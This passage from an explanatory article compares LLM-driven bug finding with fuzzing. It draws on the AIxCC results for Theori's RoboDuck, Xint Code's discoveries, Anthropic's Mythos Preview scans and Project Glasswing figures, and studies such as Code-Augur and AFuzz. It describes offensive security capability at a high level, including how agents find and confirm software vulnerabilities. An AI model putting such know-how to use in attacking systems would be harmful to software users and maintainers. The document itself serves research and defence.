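There is some evidence that speculative patches lowered Theori's patch accuracy. If Theori had submitted two speculative patches for every confirmed one, and only the confirmed ones had been correct, its accuracy would have been about 33%. The actual figure was 31.7%. The three systems that could patch without a PoV, those of Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, also had the lowest patch accuracies, between 23% and 33%. The other four teams were at 75% or above.

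But the same three systems also differed from their rivals in how they chose which patches to submit. The rivals calculated the smallest set of patches that would fix all their known PoVs, and so avoided submitting several patches for one bug. The rules counted a redundant patch as inaccurate even if it worked. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's inaccurate patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and think the likely cause was that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The published figures don't show how many of the 43 rejected patches lacked a PoV, so they can't be used to separate the two explanations.

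Speculative patching also cannot explain the 21 rejected PoVs. The rules did not penalise a duplicate PoV that worked, so these inputs must not have caused a reproducible crash in the organisers' tests. RoboDuck accepts only inputs that cause a crash in its own tests, so its tests probably differed from the organisers'. The study says these errors were also concentrated in a few challenges, but does not identify the cause.

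### Which part of RoboDuck earned the points?

The final's scores don't show how well the LLM-first approach worked, because every finalist ran fuzzers and a PoV earned the same points however a system produced it. Theori's 54.3 PoV points therefore combine the work of its agents and its fuzzers. The Java result is the strongest hint that the approach helped, since Theori had left Infer out of the Java system and ordinary fuzzing did badly on Java. Language models probably supplied many of the Java bug candidates, but the fuzzers may have triggered some of the bugs using seeds that agents had written.

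Other teams have the same difficulty. Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* (2026) that it was "extremely hard to say which one contributed the most" among the team's techniques. Kim also stressed that finding a bug in source code is very different from constructing an input that triggers it. A system could be good at finding bugs because of its models and good at triggering them because of its fuzzers.

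An ablation would help separate these contributions by switching off one part of a system and measuring how much worse it does. No ablation exists for the finalists' systems, and Zhang and colleagues used the original competition results rather than rerunning the systems.

The study also has a conflict of interest, because many of its authors belong to Team Atlanta and a gift from the team helped pay for the research. The conflict is unlikely to have affected the scores, since employees of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition, checked the statistics. Zhang and colleagues also report Team Atlanta's failures, including the one on poi. Bias is more of a concern where the study relies on judgement, such as in explaining why Theori submitted so many wrong patches.

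Other researchers could now check these explanations, because AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* provides all seven systems, the challenges and the scoring software. They could run RoboDuck on the same challenges once without its fuzzers and once without its PoV agents, with enough disk space to finish both runs.

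## Have better models made fuzzing unnecessary?

Language models have become much better at finding bugs since the final, as Theori predicted, but fuzzing is still useful. In the most direct comparison so far, a system that combined an agent with a fuzzer found 46% more bugs than an agent alone, but cost nearly three times as much.

### From RoboDuck to Xint Code

Theori expected an LLM-first system to improve "for free" as models did. The simplest test would be to rerun RoboDuck with newer models, but Theori doesn't appear to have published results from such a test. Instead, it announced a successor, Xint Code, in December 2025.

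Unlike RoboDuck, Xint Code needs no harnesses, and it accepts configuration files and compiled programs as well as source code. According to Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025), it maps the parts of a project that an attacker could reach, examines every line in context, and writes a readable report on each vulnerability, including its severity. Xint Code went on sale in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale AI code security analysis* (2026) reports that it can analyze millions of lines in under 12 hours.

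Like RoboDuck, Xint Code divides the work among many agents. Theori explains in *How Xint’s Predictable Pricing Solves the Token Burn Problem for AI* that it chooses a model for each task by performance and price, and it credits its success to the software that coordinates the agents. Xint Code is a poor test of the prediction because Theori changed the system and the task along with the models.

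### What outsiders have confirmed

In December 2025, the cloud security company Wiz held ZeroDay.Cloud, a hacking contest in London where entrants had to break into widely used open-source software live. Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* reports that Team Xint Code broke into three databases, PostgreSQL, Redis and MariaDB. The team won the contest and $90,000 of the $320,000 in prizes.

Theori says Xint Code found all three bugs with no humans involved "during analysis" and ranked each first in its report. Wiz's results show that the attacks worked, but not how the team found the bugs. Theori's wording leaves open whether people wrote the attacks. Four other entrants broke into Redis and two into PostgreSQL, so only the MariaDB result was unique to Xint Code.

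Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw, present since 2017, that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Theori's Taeyang Lee reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the team assigned it the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-31431. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* dates the fix to 1 April.

The flaw is real, but accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Bugcrowd, a security company, writes that Xint Code found it in about an hour from a single prompt. But Xint, the brand under which Theori sells the tool, calls the discovery AI-assisted and says it began with an insight from Lee, who was studying how the kernel's cryptographic code handles file data held in memory. Lee then used Xint Code to search the whole cryptographic subsystem. So Lee supplied the idea and chose where to look, which are difficult parts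 of the job.

Theori also reports that a critical flaw in CPython, the standard version of Python, took less than 45 minutes of human work to find, assess and fix. On its blog, Xint describes flaws that Apple and Google have patched and, in November 2026, five critical ones in the web server nginx. The 45-minute figure and the descriptions of these later finds are the firm's own.

### The same setup with a stronger model

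Anthropic has published better evidence on whether new models improve an existing system. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it initially gave only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a setup that they had already used with earlier models:

1. They put a project and its source code in a container with no internet access.
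2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs.
3. Separate copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start on the most promising files. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it, with a debugger if it wants one.
5. Another agent reviews each report and discards bugs that are real but unimportant.

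There is no separate fuzzer, although an agent with this much freedom could write one.

Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash by severity. The earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two least serious grades and reached the most serious grade, complete control of the program, ten times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this work and attributes the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Theori had predicted something very similar.

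A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, cost about $10,000 and revealed a flaw that fuzzers had missed for 16 years. The flaw appears only when a single frame has far more subdivisions than any frame in a normal video, and a fuzzer is unlikely to produce such a frame by chance.

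### How many of the findings were real?

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the following counts:

- The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202.
- Of the 1,752, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

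The 90.6% applies only to findings that the model rated serious, and few findings had led to fixes. A message on an Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard from the same day, which listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities and 97 patched ones. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic blames the small number of fixes on a shortage of people to check and fix bugs, and says that some maintainers asked it to slow down.

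*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the project began, when it listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity therefore doubts the claimed true-positive rate, which was 91.4% by then. The withdrawals make up only 9% of the ledger, about what that rate would predict, but more than half of the resolved cases. Some of the withdrawn findings may come from the 1,129 bugs that Anthropic had sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request.

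The severity ratings look less reliable. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The ledger lists 202 fixed vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own dashboard counted 421 fixes. Even the lower count leaves little doubt that the method works on real software, though how often it works is much less certain.

### Can models replace fuzzers for finding bugs?

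Results like Anthropic's can seem to support three claims: that models can replace fuzzers for finding bugs, can confirm a bug without running the program, and no longer need hand-built tools and sub-agents. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison on finding bugs. In its system, Code-Augur, an agent reads the code and reports anything suspicious. When the agent decides a piece of code is safe, it writes the assumption behind that decision into the program as a check. A fuzzer then tries to make the check fail. If the fuzzer succeeds, either the program has a bug or the agent has misunderstood the code.

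For example, in gpsd, a program that reads GPS receivers, the agent assumed that the number of visible satellites could never exceed the receiver's number of channels. The fuzzer found an input that broke this assumption and exposed a family of bugs that took gpsd's developers four months to fix completely. Checking assumptions like this also helps the fuzzer, because breaking an assumption is usually easier than causing the eventual crash.

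Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code alone and with Atlantis, the fuzzing-centred winner of the AI Cyber Challenge. Each system had four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 in model credits per challenge. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Code-Augur | Claude Code | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs from AIxCC | 33 of 39 | 32 of 39 | 25 of 39 |
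| Additional bugs in those projects | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Known bugs disclosed in early 2026 | 8 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 9 of 22 |
| Additional bugs in those projects | 50 | 26 | 20 |
| Average model cost per audit | $45.41 | $16.04 | $73.90 |

Claude Code has no built-in fuzzer, yet it found 14 of the 15 bugs in the test from Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks, where the organisers had mostly chosen targets that are easy to fuzz. An agent can therefore find many of the bugs that suit a fuzzer, as well as ones that don't.

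The comparison is rather unfair to Atlantis. Its designers built it to run on more than 20 cloud machines. It found seven fewer known AIxCC bugs than Claude Code, and the nearly identical bugs in shadowsocks account for four of those seven.

Adding a fuzzer had little effect on the number of known bugs found but a large effect on the number of additional bugs. Of the 117 bugs Code-Augur found, the agent found 54 by reading code, and the fuzzer found 45 by breaking the agent's assumptions and 18 through ordinary crashes. In the 2026 set, however, 24 of Claude Code's 26 additional bugs came from one project, assimp, and 37 of Code-Augur's 50 came from gpsd, so choosing different projects could have changed the totals considerably.

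These results are good evidence that a fuzzer helps an agent find bugs, but not that it is the best use of the money. Claude Code found 80 bugs for about a third of the cost, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether running it two or three times would have closed the gap. Luo and colleagues also designed Code-Augur and ran each system only once with Claude.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) reports a result that looks more favourable to replacing fuzzing with models. Its system, AFuzz, gives an agent a report of an old bug and asks it to work out the cause and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Over about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, three of which others had already reported. Fuzzilli, a leading fuzzer for JavaScript engines, found none in 72 hours.

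But the budgets were unequal. AFuzz worked through about 750 old bugs, which would cost around $14,000 at the average price for its default setting. Google also fuzzes V8 continuously, so Fuzzilli was looking for bugs that fuzzers had already missed. Google's fuzzers found one of the three duplicates a day before Park and Yun reported it.

AFuzz also depends on its old bug reports, some of which came from fuzzing. With $1,000 and no old reports, it found at most one bug at any setting, compared with two to four with them.

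Zhang and colleagues argue that models should keep working with other tools because they hallucinate and give different results from run to run. Park and Yun's figures support the second point. They ran AFuzz's best configuration five times on each old bug that had led to a new one in their tests, and it found the new bug again in only 32 of 105 attempts. Fuzzing is random too, but each attempt costs almost nothing, while an AFuzz attempt with this configuration costs more than $25.

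A fairer experiment would give agents, fuzzers and combinations of the two the same budget on the same software. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that makes this practical, which Luo and colleagues used for their tests. Chin and colleagues moved most of Atlantis's bug-finding components to the platform and ran them on eight projects for 24 hours each, with $50 in model credits per project. The components found ten previously unknown bugs, of which maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one by the time of writing. This is cheap for a system that relies heavily on fuzzing, but the test had no comparison group, and Chin and colleagues have not yet measured whether combining systems helps.

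### Can models confirm a bug without running the program?

This claim has much less support. Anthropic's agents run the program to check suspected bugs, AFuzz runs a test program for every suspected bug, and Code-Augur, on its benchmarks, drops any candidate it cannot produce a working input for. All three use models to identify possible bugs and execution to confirm them.

Running a program is a particularly good way to confirm memory errors. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. By contrast, the GPT-5.5 filters mentioned earlier, which judged bugs by reading code, missed many real ones.

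A crash does not always indicate a vulnerability, however, because it may happen in code that no attacker can reach, or the project may not regard it as a security problem. Garrity describes five reports about curl, of which the maintainer accepted one as a vulnerability, called one an ordinary bug and rejected three. Logic flaws such as Copy Fail need not cause a crash. Luo and colleagues looked for such flaws and checked each finding by hand. Sanitizers may become less central as better models find more bugs that sanitizers cannot detect, but a person or a tool still has to show that the program misbehaves.

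### Do models still need hand-built tools and sub-agents?

Anthropic's results suggest that a strong model needs far less structure than Theori gave RoboDuck, whose agents had specialised sub-agents and no general command line. Park and Yun tested this directly with Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing AFuzz's usual sequence of four specialised agents to a single agent with the same guidance. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

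| Effort | Four agents, $1,000 | One agent, $1,000 | Four agents, 100 old bugs | One agent, 100 old bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 bugs | 8 bugs | 9 bugs for $2,846 | 8 bugs for $1,189 |
| Medium | 2 bugs | 5 bugs | 3 bugs for $1,910 | 4 bugs for $918 |
| Low | 4 bugs | 2 bugs | 4 bugs for $766 | 0 bugs for $286 |

At high effort, the single agent found almost as many bugs per old report as the fixed sequence, and far more per dollar. It often divided the work itself, creating its own sub-agents and to-do lists. At low effort, the fixed sequence did better. The numbers are small, but they suggest that hand-built structure matters most when the model reasons less.

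Custom tools have lasted better than fixed roles. Park and Yun found that agents looked only at the latest entries in a project's history, so they made the tool shuffle the entries. They also had to warn agents when time was running out, because some kept repeating tasks without making progress. Theori had made similar corrections to RoboDuck. Denying RoboDuck's agents a command line looks more dated, since Claude Code and Code-Augur's agents both have one.

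Theori still thinks that structure matters more than the model. *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System* (Martin, 2026) argues this on the company's behalf, and in November 2026 Xint warned that models in a simple loop keep returning to the same code and ideas. Theori and Anthropic each have a commercial reason for their view, since Theori sells the structure and Anthropic sells the models.

Luo and colleagues provide some independent support for Theori. Code-Augur with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, found an average of 100 bugs across both sets at $2.19 per audit. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 80 at $16.04. Code-Augur's structure, which included a fuzzer, more than made up for the cheaper model.
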